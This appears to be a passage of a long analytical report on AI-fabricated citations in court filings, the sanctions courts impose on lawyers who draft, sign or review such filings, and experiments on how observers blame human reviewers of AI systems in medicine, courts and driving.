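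In *Ayinde* (2025), the English Divisional Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, and that lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty. This duty doesn't depend on a signature. The court heard two cases together. In one, a solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI, and 18 of the cases cited did not exist. The solicitor apologised, and the court referred him to his regulator. In the other, a barrister had cited five fake cases and denied using AI. The court decided that her conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings, but referred her to her regulator instead.

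### How a case gets into the database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a public database of such decisions since April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and covers the United States best because its court records are easier to get.

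Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a case if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough, though he makes some exceptions at his discretion. Most of the people in the database were representing themselves. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) puts the number of cases involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. A separate British tracker by the barrister Matthew Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October 2026.

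The number of cases Charlotin logs is falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He logged 117 in the first seven or eight weeks of the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models, but some recent decisions may not have reached him yet.

Courts can't always tell where a fake citation came from. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, a lawyer admitted that two cases in her brief did not exist but said that no generative AI had written that part. Nebraska's Supreme Court did not settle whether AI had written it, because a lawyer has to verify citations either way, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) points out that another tracker of AI incidents listed the case anyway.

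### The drafter and the signer

In the first famous case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers filled these roles. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a brief against an airline. He was not admitted to practise in the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. LoDuca checked the style but read none of the cases, at least six of which did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge asked about them, the two stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. Charlotin notes that Castel punished them for the original error, for failing as gatekeepers, and for defending the fake cases when questioned.

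*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) separates the roles more finely. A prisoner was suing the former head of Alabama's prison system, whose lawyers at the firm Butler Snow filed two motions with five false citations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025) goes through the five lawyers named on the motions one by one:

| Lawyer | Part in the motions | Checking | Result |
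|---|---|---|---|
| Reeves, partner | Added cases he had found with ChatGPT | None | Sanctioned |
| Cranford | Wrote the first drafts, signed and filed | Grammar and typing errors only | Sanctioned |
| Lunsford, head of the group | Let Cranford use his name on both | Briefly scanned one motion | Sanctioned |
| Chism, junior lawyer | Name on one motion, copied on emails | None | Released |
| Potter | Name on one motion, by mistake | Never saw it | Released |

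Judge Anna Manasco did not consider a name on a document enough for a penalty, so she did not sanction Chism or Potter. Lunsford hadn't read the first motion either, but she sanctioned him because he had taken on responsibility for the filing and neglected it. He ran the team, held the state's appointment and had let Cranford use his name.

She also gave the three sanctioned lawyers the same penalty, although only Reeves knew that the citations came from ChatGPT. Cranford said that he didn't normally check citations his supervisors had added. The judge replied that even a spot check would have revealed the problem. She removed all three from the case, referred them to the bar and reprimanded them publicly. They had to send her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case.

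Earlier courts had been more lenient with lawyers who signed a filing but did not draft it. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), two lawyers had authorised their signatures on a filing they had not been shown. The judge fined them $1,000 each and fined the lawyer who drafted it $3,000.

The order in *Lacey v. State Farm*, from C.D. Cal. (2025), the federal court for central California, describes how a lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to produce an outline and sent it to K&L Gates. Lawyers there built it into the brief and filed it, without knowing or asking whether AI had written the outline. Nobody at either firm checked the citations, and about nine of the 27 were wrong. When Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute, questioned two of them, K&L Gates removed those two and sent back a brief that still contained at least half a dozen AI errors.

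Wilner called this "a collective debacle". He ordered the firms to pay $31,100 but did not penalize any individual lawyer. He also threw out the briefs and refused the firms' client the documents she had been seeking, though she had done nothing wrong. Other courts have made clients pay. American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that the judge in the Ader case ordered both the defendants and their lawyers to cover costs after the lawyers had at first denied using unchecked AI.

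In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), one lawyer filled both roles. He wrote a draft, used ChatGPT to improve it and ran the result through other AI tools to check for errors, but he didn't read the cases before filing. A California appeal court found that 21 of the 23 quotations from cases in his opening brief were fabricated, and fined him $10,000. It refused to award his opponents their legal fees because, according to ABA Journal, they had apparently not noticed the fabrications until the court did.

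### When the firm's paperwork works

The most informative order of late 2026 came from Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles the state's corporate disputes. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, Richard Rollo signed a brief that he had drafted and condensed with the help of an AI search tool. Unlike the Alabama lawyers, he had arranged a check. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, he gave the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the cases himself. The cases were real, but the brief misquoted and misdescribed them. The day after his opponents pointed out the errors, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the wrong descriptions.

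Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, wrote that a lawyer can't meet the duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". In November she ordered Rollo, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500 himself. She found exceptional circumstances for excusing the firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, because its policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and more than 200 of its employees had completed training in AI ethics.

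Butler Snow avoided sanctions in a similar way. It had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023 and required written permission and full checks for any use of it in research. Judge Manasco found that the firm had acted reasonably.

In both cases the firm had a diligence defence based on documents that told individual lawyers to be careful. This is about as close as the court record comes to liability absorption as critics describe it. A written policy that "a lawyer must review all AI output" makes a lawyer the reviewer, and if the output is wrong, the policy helps the firm show that the reviewer was at fault.

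Reeves admitted that he knew the rule and broke it, and a firm can't watch every partner, so it would be unfair to call the policies a sham. But firms can do more than issue instructions. Butler Snow said only after the scandal that it would require someone to confirm every citation before filing, and its general counsel conceded that it needed to tell junior lawyers to verify what their seniors sent them. A rule that excused firms only if they had checks like these would give them more reason to organise them. Judges have the power to put that pressure on firms, as they did in *Lacey*, where the firms paid and the individual lawyers didn't.

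### Care, candour and the size of the penalty

Judges don't seem to care much whether a fake citation did any harm, which fits a rule based on the lawyer's conduct. Butler Snow argued that real cases supported the same legal points, and Judge Manasco called this "a stroke of pure luck". Wilner dismissed a similar argument as a weak "no-harm, no-foul" defence. Rollo had to pay even though his clients had already won their dispute.

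The size of the penalty is harder to link to how careful the lawyer was. Rollo had delegated the check and paid $2,500, while the lawyer in *Noland* had checked with software and paid $10,000. LoDuca had skimmed for style and shared a $5,000 penalty. But these cases come from different courts and differ in the number of fakes and in what the lawyers did afterwards. Judges also disagree about how much punishment is enough. A federal judge barred a lawyer from a Massachusetts case in September 2026 and ordered him to pay costs of up to $10,000 over three bad filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

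Candour afterwards seems to matter more. Belanger (2025), in *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, reviewed 23 cases from Charlotin's database in which courts had sanctioned lawyers. In many, the judges noted that admitting AI use was the simplest way to avoid or reduce a penalty. Wilner spared the individuals in *Lacey* because their apologies were full and sincere. In August 2026 the federal judge Jennifer Choe-Groves (2026) imposed no sanction on a lawyer who had filed AI-written arguments without proper review, partly because the lawyer appreciated how serious this was.

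Evasion has the opposite effect. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit sanctioned a lawyer $2,500 after she filed hallucinated citations and then gave evasive answers about them (Coale 2026, *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*). Brinsa reports that a federal prosecutor said his filing contained fabricated quotations because he had filed a draft by mistake. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had intentionally breached his duty of candour in giving that explanation.

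*Johnson* is the main counterexample. The three lawyers admitted the error within days and apologised, but still received a harsher penalty than the two in *Mata*, who had defended their fakes. Judge Manasco took their remorse into account when she decided not to suspend them. She also held it against Lunsford that he had first asked to skip the hearing.

Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* covers a Delaware case in which a judge found three lawyers in breach but penalised only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway. The judge may have spared him because he'd had little chance to check the brief, because he accepted responsibility, or both.

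Giving lighter sanctions to lawyers who admit their mistakes does little to reward checking, because a lawyer who opened none of the cited cases can confess as sincerely as one who checked most of them. Leniency may still be worthwhile, since a prompt confession saves the court and the other side a good deal of work.

In *Reasonable or Overreach?*, a critique of the *Johnson* decision, Artigliere and Hamilton (2025) argue that courts should distinguish reckless misconduct from honest mistakes, and they question harsh sanctions where the substantive harm is small. This distinction would still give lawyers a reason to check their filings, but judges need a way to tell recklessness from an honest mistake.

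### Why careful reviewers are missing

None of the signers in the main cases had personally looked up the citations, so these cases are poor evidence on claim 2, that consequences fall on reviewers however well they reviewed. Testing that claim would require examples of lawyers who checked properly and still missed something. Fake citations provide hardly any such examples, because a lawyer who looks one up in a legal database finds that the case isn't there and deletes it before filing.

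Checking whether a cited case exists takes a minute or two and catches almost every fake, so a fake case that reaches a court is close to proof that nobody checked. This check is about as far as a reviewer can get from the weak check in the incentive argument. A judge would therefore punish nearly the same people whether the rule was to punish every fake citation automatically or to punish only carelessness.

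The case reports also lack a comparison group, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs lawyers file, how many they check, or how many fakes go unnoticed. Lawyers whom fines have frightened into checking don't appear in the reports, so a long list of offenders doesn't show that fines fail. This weakens Judge Manasco's reasoning that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". Better models would also produce a fall in cases like the one during 2026, so that fall doesn't show that sanctions work.

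The record also contains little about people without lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York's state judges were not imposing big fines on them.

### Errors that take reading to find

The more interesting cases will involve errors that a quick search misses. Hicks distinguishes errors by the check needed to catch them. A database lookup is enough to catch a case that doesn't exist, but finding out that later courts have overturned a real case requires a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions. Noticing that a real case doesn't support the point requires reading it carefully. Recognizing a subtle concession that gives away too much requires a lawyer who knows the client, and Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes made such concessions.

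False quotations and false statements of law may be replacing fake cases. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem now often takes these forms. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that a real case cited for the wrong point passes a database check, and a quick skim may confirm that it concerns a related area of law.

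Opposing lawyers also miss these errors, or at least don't point them out. In *Lifetime Well v. IBSpot*, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places where a motion misquoted a case or relied on one that didn't apply. The other side flagged only one quotation, though it had good reason to attack the motion.

Courts may treat these errors more leniently, partly for the good reason that a lawyer can read a case carefully and still get it wrong. Judge Manasco wrote that not every error is reckless, and that lawyers can reasonably disagree about what an authority stands for. But the same leniency wrongly protects a lawyer who read nothing, because a chatbot's misreading looks just like a human one. A lawyer who did read the case carefully would then need notes to prove it, as the insurance doctor does for her eleven o'clock refusal.

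*Leiske* shows that courts will punish a lawyer for misdescribing real cases. But the brief also contained invented quotations, which exposed the problem, and Rollo admitted that he hadn't verified the brief. A harder case would be one in which the signer had read every authority, kept notes to prove it, and still passed on the AI's mistake.

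## Experiments on whom observers blame

The court records contain almost no reviewers who checked carefully and still let an error through, but experimenters can invent them. They write a short story (a vignette) in which something goes wrong, randomly assign readers to versions that differ in a detail or two, and ask each group who is to blame. If the groups answer differently, either those details or chance caused the difference.

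Most of these experiments bear on claim 1, that the reviewer bears the consequences. A few vary how the person did the job, and so test claim 2 more directly than anything in the case law. The experiments measure moral blame or the verdicts of mock jurors, so they reveal little about what employers and licensing boards do.

### The missed brain bleed

In 2025 Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues published a study in *NEJM AI* in which more than 1,300 ordinary people acted as jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the two cases they judged. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed a chest abnormality in a patient who later died. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of a case, but the versions differed in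 whether an AI system had also examined the scan, what it had found, and whether the jurors learned how often the AI was wrong.

These were the results for the brain bleed:

| What the AI did | Jurors siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| There was no AI | Just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and jurors learned its error rate | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

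Liability absorption is at issue only where both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleed. In that case, half of the jurors sided against the radiologist, only slightly fewer than when there was no AI.

When the AI was right and the radiologist contradicted it, the share of jurors siding with the patient was 1.5 times as large. Some of that increase is fair, because a correct warning is a reason to look harder, and a doctor who still sees nothing after a warning has arguably done a worse job than one who had no warning. But the jurors knew that the warning was correct, and the radiologist didn't. An AI that flags bleeds will also flag some healthy brains, and part of the radiologist's job is to dismiss those false alarms.

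The error rate in the table is the false omission rate, the share of the AI's all-clear results that are wrong. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right, and that hearing about its mistakes gives them more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. That doesn't quite explain the drop from a half to a third, because in that version the radiologist and the AI agreed. Perhaps jurors reasoned that if the AI sometimes misses bleeds too, this one must have been hard to see. A stricter juror could have concluded that a doctor whose AI misses bleeds ought to look more carefully. The error rate has nothing to do with how this radiologist read this scan, yet disclosing it changed more verdicts than adding the AI had.

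### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's group then reused the brain bleed scenario and varied the radiologist's procedure. The paper, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged the scan, that the radiologist had seen no bleeding, and that the patient had suffered irreversible brain damage after treatment with a blood thinner. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it.

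Among participants whose case described a single reading, 106 of 142 (74.7%) found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) of those whose case described two readings. If the number of readings made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in about 2 of every 10,000 experiments.

This contradicts claim 2 as its supporters usually state it. The AI, the mistake and the injury were identical, but people judged the radiologist less harshly when the radiologist worked differently. The 52.9% is close to the 56% in the earlier study for a radiologist who had no AI. The comparison is rough because the experiments were separate, but an extra reading seems to have removed most of the penalty for contradicting the AI.

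However, the participants rewarded a procedure they could see. They learned how many times the radiologist had looked, but not how well. Two readings may well be better than one, because the AI can't sway an opinion the doctor has already formed, but both may also be cursory. A hospital that mainly wanted protection from lawsuits could require a first reading without allowing extra time for it.

The experiment changed both the number of readings and their order, so it can't show which one affected people's judgments. If the order matters, the insurance doctor's employer could have her type her own decision before the AI's draft appears, which would make her think and leave a record that she had. If only the number matters, a second "approve" button would protect her just as well but do nothing for patients.

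Even with two readings, more than half of the participants considered the radiologist at fault. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, co-author Grayson Baird argues that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because if they turn out to be wrong, "this will be used against you". Patients then have unnecessary scans and follow-up appointments, which is the lopsided caution that McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts.

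### Accepting and rejecting advice

The first experiment on this penalty in medicine responded to legal scholars' warnings that doctors would increase their liability by following unusual AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) surveyed a representative sample of Americans in March 2020 and analysed the answers of the 1,356 people who passed their checks. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

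Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 Americans. They added 1,358 German adults and, over 2023 and 2024, 248 German physicians. German courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinions often settle malpractice cases, so in practice doctors there judge other doctors.

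In all four samples, people rated a doctor who accepted standard advice as more reasonable than one who rejected it. When the advice was nonstandard, accepting and rejecting it scored about the same, although in 2020 accepting had a small advantage. The reason becomes clearer if the averages are grouped by the dose the patient received:

| Sample | Dose given | AI had advised it | AI had advised the other dose | Gain from AI backing |
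|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| US adults, 2020 | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.22 |
| US adults, 2023 | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 | 0.42 |
| US adults, 2023 | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.42 |
| German adults | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 | 0.30 |
| German adults | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 | 0.07 |
| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 | 0.24 |
| German physicians | Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 | 0.76 |

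In the 2020 experiment, a doctor gained 1.22 points by following the AI's advice, whichever dose it recommended, and 0.68 points by giving the standard dose, whether or not the AI had recommended it. A doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose therefore lost both gains. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, she could get only one of them, so her two options scored fairly close together.

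The American part of Tacconelli and colleagues' study, which they present as a replication, found the same pattern. But the effect of the AI's backing fell by about two-thirds, from 1.22 points to 0.42. Americans may have become less impressed by medical AI in those three years, or the two online panels may have attracted different people. The AI's backing made no detectable difference to how German adults rated a doctor who gave the nonstandard dose. German physicians, however, rated that dose as highly as the standard one if the AI had recommended it.

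A reviewer is in the worst position after wrongly overriding a conventional recommendation. Overriding an unusual one is much safer, which is fairly reassuring because drafts that depart from normal practice are often the ones that most need a second opinion. The studies varied only the advice and the decision, so they do not show how much a good written reason would protect a doctor who overrides the advice.

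The doctors who were judged most favorably had accepted bad advice from the AI. Its advice was wrong for the patient whenever the doctor accepted it and right whenever the doctor rejected it. These results count somewhat against claim 1, since people were fairly forgiving of a reviewer who let an AI error through. They also support claim 3, because approving was safer for the doctor than overriding whenever the AI recommended what most doctors would do.

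The penalty may hardly affect the insurance doctor. When she overrides a refusal, the patient gets the scan, and patients seldom sue over an insurer's decision to pay. Her wrong overrides cost the insurer money, so any penalty for them would come from her manager rather than a jury.

The ratings also show that harm alone doesn't lead people to condemn a doctor. The patient was worse off in every version, but every average in the later study is above 4, the midpoint of the scale. German physicians were the most lenient. The instructions may partly explain these ratings, since they limited the question to whether the doctor had acted as a reasonably careful practitioner might, and people seem able to apply a conduct test when given one.

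### A judge with an algorithm

Other researchers have looked for the same penalty outside medicine and not found it. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy wrote a story about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decides alone. In others an algorithm, a probation officer or both have recommended probation or prison. Before analysing the data, they preregistered their predictions that agreeing with the algorithm would reduce the blame on the judge and disagreeing would increase it.

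In two American samples, of 923 and 1,842 people, participants blamed a judge who had an algorithm's recommendation slightly more than a judge who decided alone. Blame was higher by about 9% of the scale when the judge had followed the algorithm and 6% when the judge had defied it, and the difference between these increases was not significant. In a third sample of 1,423 people, neither effect was significant. Participants did blame the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but this didn't reduce the blame they assigned to the judge.

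A follow-up analysis suggests that the average may combine two opposing reactions. When the judge defied the algorithm, people who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33% more than people who trusted them least. When the judge followed the algorithm, some participants thought the judge had abdicated responsibility, and one wrote of judges that "they hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this feeling accounts for about two-thirds of the effect of agreeing with the algorithm, but warn that the estimate is fragile.

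These results do conflict with the medical studies, because Ozer and colleagues also held the decision fixed and changed only the advice. The difference in roles may explain some of the conflict, since people expect a hospital doctor to consult tools but expect a judge to use their own judgment. Participants also answered different questions, and someone can think that a reasonable doctor might have made a decision and still blame the doctor for it.

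Ozer and colleagues also included a human adviser, which the radiology studies did not. Participants blamed the judge about as much for defying the probation officer as for defying the algorithm. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), another study of bail decisions, similarly found that people attribute similar levels of blame and liability to AI and human advisers. Bernstein's jurors might have judged a radiologist just as harshly for overruling a correct colleague as for overruling a correct AI. If so, the "AI penalty" is a penalty for ignoring good advice, and reviewers would have faced it long before AI existed.

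### When the person could not have prevented it

Elish's accident histories couldn't separate deserved blame from undeserved blame. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested her idea more directly in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. Their 250 participants read about a car that drives itself successfully for a long time, meets a situation it can't handle, and asks the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to do so, and the car crashes.

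Each of the five versions had 50 readers. In one, the driver was paying full attention. In the other four, the driver had been distracted for a short or a long time, either deliberately (such as by looking for a podcast) or unintentionally (such as by a wandering mind). Participants rated from 0 to 100 how aware the driver was, how able to take control, and how responsible for the crash. They also rated the responsibility of the car and its manufacturer.

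Participants rated distracted drivers about 31 points less aware than the attentive one, and they recognised that a less aware driver was less able to step in. Yet they blamed drivers they thought incapable of preventing the crash as much as drivers they thought capable. In the statistical model, the car received about 65 points less blame than the driver and the manufacturer about 56 points less, and the driver's state did not shift blame towards either.

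People blamed a driver who was reading the news about as much as one whose mind drifted after a long uneventful stretch. Blaming the driver who was reading isn't obviously unfair, because that driver chose to be in no position to react. It is harder to defend blaming the other driver, since nearly everybody's mind drifts in that situation.

The attentive driver is the best test of claim 2 because that driver did the job as well as it can be done. Participants held this driver about 10 points less responsible than the distracted ones, so good monitoring reduced blame a little. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points.

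Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that people blame the user of an autonomous machine more if it has a manual mode, even if the user lacked the time or ability to use it. ACSH's *The Illusion of Control* describes one of the team's surveys, in which 454 Americans read about a self-driving car that injured a child. When the car had an override, participants saw the person inside as more of a cause of the injury and found it easier to imagine that person preventing it.

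The insurance doctor has an override button for each of her three hundred drafts. This evidence suggests that people will blame her more because she has that button, whether or not she has time to use it.

A medical experiment suggests that bad design by people higher up doesn't reduce the blame on the person operating the system. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two studies in which a total of 780 participants read about a patient who died after a hospital's AI triage system wrongly classified them as low priority. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

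In some versions, the nurse had to authorise each of the system's decisions, which engineers call having a human "in the loop". In others, the nurse was "on the loop" and stepped in only when necessary. Participants gave the nurse very similar ratings in both roles, although regulators and scholars pay a lot of attention to the distinction. Only removing the nurse from the loop changed the ratings much.

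The second study, with 520 of the participants, varied whether the system was sound enough to deploy. A sound system responds to the considerations that people think should decide the case, and at least one person understands what it can and can't do. When the system didn't meet these conditions, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but their rating of the nurse's responsibility didn't change.

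This is a mixed result for claim 1, since neither the nurse nor the board could shift blame to the other. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, a preregistered Dutch experiment with 2,483 people, likewise found no sign that citizens excuse a public body because it was an algorithm that discriminated.

### The human and the machine

Much of the best-known evidence on whether people favour the machine over the human when assigning blame comes from studies of cars. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) considered hypothetical cars with a main driver and a second driver who watches and can intervene. Either could be a human or a machine. Their preprint, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), gives the figures. In the first study, 786 Americans rated, from 0 to 100, how blameworthy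 each driver was for a pedestrian's death and how far each had caused it. The two ratings followed similar patterns, so the researchers combined them.

When only the second driver made a mistake, by swerving into the pedestrian, people blamed that driver heavily, whether it was a human (with a blame score of 87) or a machine (84). When both drivers made a mistake, because the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second did nothing, people blamed the human more in either role. A human watching over a machine scored 73, and the machine 57. When the machine watched over the human, the human scored 78 and the machine 53.

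A reviewer who approves a bad draft is in the position of the human watching over the machine. The study also included cars with two human drivers, who scored about 74 each, and cars with two machines, which scored about 68 each. The human got roughly the same blame next to a machine as next to another human, so the study does not clearly show the human taking on extra blame. The machine's score, however, fell when a human shared control.

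This isn't quite Elish's moral crumple zone, because the machine escaped some blame but the human did not receive it. For a manufacturer, the result is almost as convenient. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will put too little pressure on carmakers because they blame the machine less, and suggest that regulators may need to step in.

The researchers could not explain the discount. Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so lower expectations of the machine did not account for it. The discount disappeared in a third study, in which any choice would kill either one pedestrian or five. As a real-world parallel, the preprint describes a rumour that a Tesla driver who died in 2016 while using Autopilot had been watching a Harry Potter film. Investigators found no evidence for it.

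*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people in total. In the scenario, a two-member team at a bank processes loan applications, and an internal investigation finds that the team made an error, such as discriminating against applicants. Participants don't learn which member was at fault. They divide responsibility between the two with a slider, on which 100 means that the first member, who is always human, is entirely responsible. The second member is either an AI system or a human colleague.

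| Experiment | First member | Share when paired with an AI | Share when paired with a human | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602 people), serious harm | Someone else | About 65 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296 people) | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 (601 people) | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
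| 4 | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The effect size *d* is the gap between the groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The human's share was larger alongside an AI every time, including when participants imagined being that human. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the experiments, which leaves more room to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. All four results were in the same direction and the data are public, which partly makes up for this.

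The slider is the bigger problem, because any responsibility that participants take off the AI has to go to the human. They can't assign it to the bank's managers or the company that sold the software. If people reacted exactly as they did in Awad's study, blaming the machine less and judging the human as usual, the slider would still record extra responsibility for the human. The experiments therefore show how people divide blame when they have to, but they don't show that anyone receives more of it.

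Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation is that people see an AI as less free to choose than a person, because it works within limits others have set. In the second experiment, this perception accounted for a bit under half of the effect. If they are right, an insurer that calls the AI's outputs "drafts" and its doctor "the decision-maker" may be shifting blame onto the doctor in the public's mind as well as in the contract.

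### Studies in which the machine comes off worse

Other experiments have found that people blame the machine more. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, asked 198 people in one study and 317 in another to judge drivers who made mistakes and crashed. The stories differed only in whether the driver was a human or an automated car. In both studies, people blamed the automated car more overall. They also rated it as more likely to make a mistake, so they weren't blaming it for falling short of an expectation that machines drive better. They may hold machines to a higher standard. RAND's *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* also reports an "algorithmic penalty" in judgments about employment decisions.

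AI can also reduce the blame on the human. *Intelligence brings responsibility* asked people to judge a human driver who crashed while an AI assistant was either active or switched off. When the assistant was active, people rated the driver less responsible (*d* = 0.54) and the assistant more responsible (*d* = 0.95). In *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine*, Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,653 Germans, who tended to attribute moral responsibility to an AI that had supported a physician's diagnosis.

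These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different situations. Franklin's automated cars drove alone, so there was no human to share the blame. In Awad's study, people blamed the machine less than the human only when the two shared control and both made mistakes. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found much the same in three studies with 628 people, covering driving, medicine and the military. When a human and a machine acted independently, people blamed whichever had broken a norm, whether human or machine.

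Researchers have also made different comparisons. Some compare the human's blame with the machine's, while others compare it with the blame the human would have received without the machine. The human can easily receive more blame than the machine but no more than they would have without it, as in Awad's study.

How participants are asked to assign blame also affects the results. Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, studied how seeing a humanlike mind in an AI affects blame. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, participants assigned less blame to the company involved when they had to divide the blame, but not when they rated each party separately. Nyilasy's participants had to divide the blame, while Awad's rated each driver separately. Journalists can blame everyone at once, but a civil jury apportioning fault has to make the percentages add up to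 100, so having participants divide the blame is the better model of some trials.

Most of these points count against a reviewer who approves a bad AI draft. She shares control with the machine, both have made errors, and her employer presents the AI as an assistant. It would help her if the story made it obvious that only the machine had erred.

### From a questionnaire to a courtroom

People answering an online survey decide alone, in minutes, whereas jurors hear days of evidence and then have to persuade each other. Franklin and colleagues argue that even a slight leaning against one party can grow when people influence each other, because the majority tends to win over the rest. Discussion could also shrink a difference, for instance if a juror asked what the radiologist had done during that second reading. These experiments can't show which is more common.

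The experiments also leave out lawyers. Tobia and colleagues point out that real jurors would hear one expert defend the decision to follow the AI and another attack it. Bernstein's error rates give an idea of how much one additional fact can change people's judgments, and a competent lawyer would introduce dozens. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but the two sides settle with a likely verdict in mind, so the attitudes of potential jurors can still affect what a patient receives.

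Nothing is at stake for the participants. Someone who gives a rating on a slider hasn't decided that a loan officer should lose her job, and might hesitate to if asked. The samples are also more attentive than the public from which juries are drawn. Tobia and colleagues dropped about a third of the people who finished their survey, mostly for failing comprehension checks, though including them didn't change the results. Tacconelli and colleagues left nearly half of their American participants out of their analysis.

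The most serious limitation for claim 2 is that the vignettes state as fact how the reviewer worked. Participants believed that the radiologist had read the scan twice because the story said so, but in court the other side could dispute it. The benefit of a second reading, about 22 percentage points, would go only to a radiologist who had evidence of the first reading.

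## Experiments on how answerable reviewers behave

Mock jurors are kinder to a radiologist who reads a scan twice, but patients benefit only if the prospect of being judged changes how radiologists read. Claim 3 predicts that this prospect will make reviewers approve more and check less. Psychologists initially hoped for the opposite, that people who expect to answer for their decisions would check a machine more carefully. In their experiments, accountability usually means expecting to explain oneself to a researcher afterwards. Hardly anyone has tested how reviewers behave when they face a real penalty.

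### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias with a simple flight simulator. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a target, watched gauges and reported their position. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always accurate.

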